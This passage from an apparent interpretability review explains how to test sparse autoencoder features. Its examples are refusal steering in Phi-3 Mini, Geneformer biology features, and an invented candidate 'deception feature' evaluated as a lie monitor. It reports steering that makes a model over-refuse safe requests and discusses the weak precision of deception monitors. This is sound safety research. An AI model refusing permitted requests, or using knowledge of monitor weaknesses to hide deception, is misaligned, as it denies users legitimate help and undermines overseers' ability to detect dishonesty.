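Being easy to interpret is not much of a guide either. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models. They scored each SAE on how well descriptions of its features predicted where those features fired, and on how well its features steered the model. The rank correlation between the scores was 0.30, so the more interpretable of two SAEs steered better about 65% of the time. (The paper writes this correlation as tau, but it is Kendall's coefficient and has nothing to do with the specificity index.)

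The researchers also selected features by how much amplifying each one changed the model's next-token predictions. This raised average steering scores from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, on a scale that runs to 2. More interpretable SAEs did not gain more from the selection. Because the study compares whole SAEs, it does not show whether the more interpretable features within one SAE steer better than the rest.

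### Changing the feature and measuring everything else

Setting a feature to zero tests whether the behaviour depends on it, and raising its activation tests whether the feature can produce the behaviour. Either result is hard to interpret without knowing what else changed.

An early experiment on refusal shows why. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) examined Phi-3 Mini's refusal of a single request for instructions to make a Molotov cocktail. Fewer than 100 features fired on at least two tokens of the reply. The researchers raised the activations of candidates from these features one at a time and chose the feature that most consistently increased refusals of other unsafe requests. They then held its activation at a fixed value on every token.

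| Measure | No steering | Feature held at 10 | Feature held at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused | 58% | 91% | 96% |
| Safe requests refused | 6% | 41% | 68% |
| Difference | 52 points | 50 points | 28 points |
| Accuracy on MMLU (general knowledge) | 69% | 59% | 36% |
| Accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83% | 70% | 36% |

Steering with the feature set to 12 also made attempts to wear down the model's refusals over several messages less successful, lowering their success rate from 56% to 33%. A safety instruction in the prompt lowered the rate to 29% and left MMLU accuracy almost unchanged.

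The feature clearly causes refusals. But the difference in refusal rates between unsafe and safe requests did not grow, so raising the feature made the model more reluctant in general and no better at recognising harm. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so the lost accuracy came from mistakes. On MMLU, the steered model strongly favoured option C. Raising a feature for philosophy also lowered accuracy, in some cases by more, so much of the damage probably came from their steering method rather than anything specific to refusal. More recent results are better, and *Steering LLMs?* reports that SAEs can outperform simple steering baselines.

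General damage to the model can also look like an effect on the behaviour. When Ma and colleagues raised their top three candidate reasoning features, accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, fell from 38% to 14%, 20% and 33%. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the 14% score suggests that the steered model often failed to give a usable answer. That is weak evidence about whether the feature represents reasoning.

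One control is to add random directions of the same size, at several strengths, and repeat everything on unrelated tasks. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did this for features whose top activations were statements such as disclaimers about being an AI. Raising the features changed the style instead, to a contemplative voice in a Qwen model and a collective "we" in a Gemma model, so the label based on top activations described when the features fired but not their effect on the output.

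They also found three features that could substitute for one another. Suppressing any one of them left unrelated tasks intact, but suppressing all three at the same strength reduced the answers to placeholder text. If zeroing one deception feature has no effect, other features may therefore be compensating. If zeroing a whole group stops the lies, the researcher has to check that the model can still do other tasks. The test also needs many prompts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier work reporting that steering effects vary between prompts and sometimes run opposite to the intended direction.

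### Whether the response is specific

A feature that reacts when the behaviour changes may also react to many other changes. For example, Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained SAEs on Geneformer, which learned from the gene activity of about 30 million cells. Of the SAEs' 82,525 working features, 52% matched a known pathway or other biological category.

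Many of these features passed an intervention test. Kendiukhov set 50 well-annotated features to zero, one at a time, and measured how much Geneformer's predictions changed. For the median feature, the predictions for genes in its own category changed 2.36 times as much as those for other genes.

A harder test used cells in which experimenters had suppressed a single gene. Suppressing 92 of the 100 genes tested changed at least one feature. Forty-eight of the genes produce transcription factors, proteins that control the activity of other genes, so each has a list of genes it should affect. The features that responded matched this list for only 3 of the 48. Most features apparently responded to a change in the cell's state without representing which genes the transcription factor controls.

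The test had limited power because, on average, only two or three features responded to each suppressed gene, and the database of known targets is incomplete. Retraining the SAE on cells from several tissues raised the number of transcription factors with a specific response to 5 of 48, but three lost their specific response while five others gained one, which looks more like noise than improvement. Kendiukhov concludes, plausibly, that Geneformer itself lacks the information. But both SAEs had the same design and were tested against the same database, so either the design or the database could also be responsible.

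For a deception feature, the equivalent is to edit the same lies in several separate ways. One edit makes the reply truthful, while the others keep the lie but change the topic, the style or the usual wording. The feature should respond much more to the truthful edit than to the rest. Tau can summarise this if it is calculated across edits instead of conditions, using the size of the change in firing rate instead of the rate itself. The researcher still has to check which edit produced the largest change, and needs enough texts to distinguish small changes from chance.

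### A decision on one candidate

Suppose the leading feature from the invented panel goes through all these tests, with 1,000 texts for each result.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Original panel | Tau of 0.85; fires on 40% of lies, 4% of honest answers and 20% of refusals |
| New scenarios | Fires on 38% of lies and 5% of honest answers |
| Usual words removed, lie kept | Fires on 31% |
| Usual words kept, lie removed | Fires on 9% |
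| Topic changed, lie kept | Fires on 34% |
| Style made formal, lie kept | Fires on 36% |
| Kinds of lie scored separately | Fires on 62% of omissions and 18% of fabrications |
| Feature set to zero | Share of replies that are lies goes from 50% to 49% |
| Feature raised | Lies rise to 55%, compared with 54% for random directions; accuracy in mathematics falls from 80% to 71% |

The wording explains part of the score but not most of it. Removing the lie lowers the firing rate by 31 points, while removing the usual words lowers it by 9, changing the topic by 6 and changing the style by 4. Tau over the four edits is 0.80, and removing the lie causes the largest drop, as expected if the feature tracks lying.

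The interventions provide no evidence that the feature causes lies. Setting it to zero changed the rate of lying by one percentage point, which is within sampling error. Raising it affected the rate no more than raising a random direction did, and made the model worse at mathematics. Other features might be compensating, so the researcher can report finding no effect but can't conclude that the feature plays no part.

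These results support the fairly narrow claim that, in scenarios like these, the feature tends to fire when the model leaves out something the user needs to know, even without its usual wording. They do not justify calling it the model's deception feature, since it misses 82% of fabrications. It would also make a poor monitor by itself, because at its firing rates in the new scenarios, its precision would be only about 7% if one answer in 100 were deceptive.

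The refusals suggest that the feature may track something even simpler, the withholding of information, because a model that refuses also withholds something, though openly. The next test should therefore use replies that withhold information honestly, such as one stating that a colleague's salary is confidential. If the feature fires on those as often as on omissions, it tracks withholding, and its label should not mention deception.
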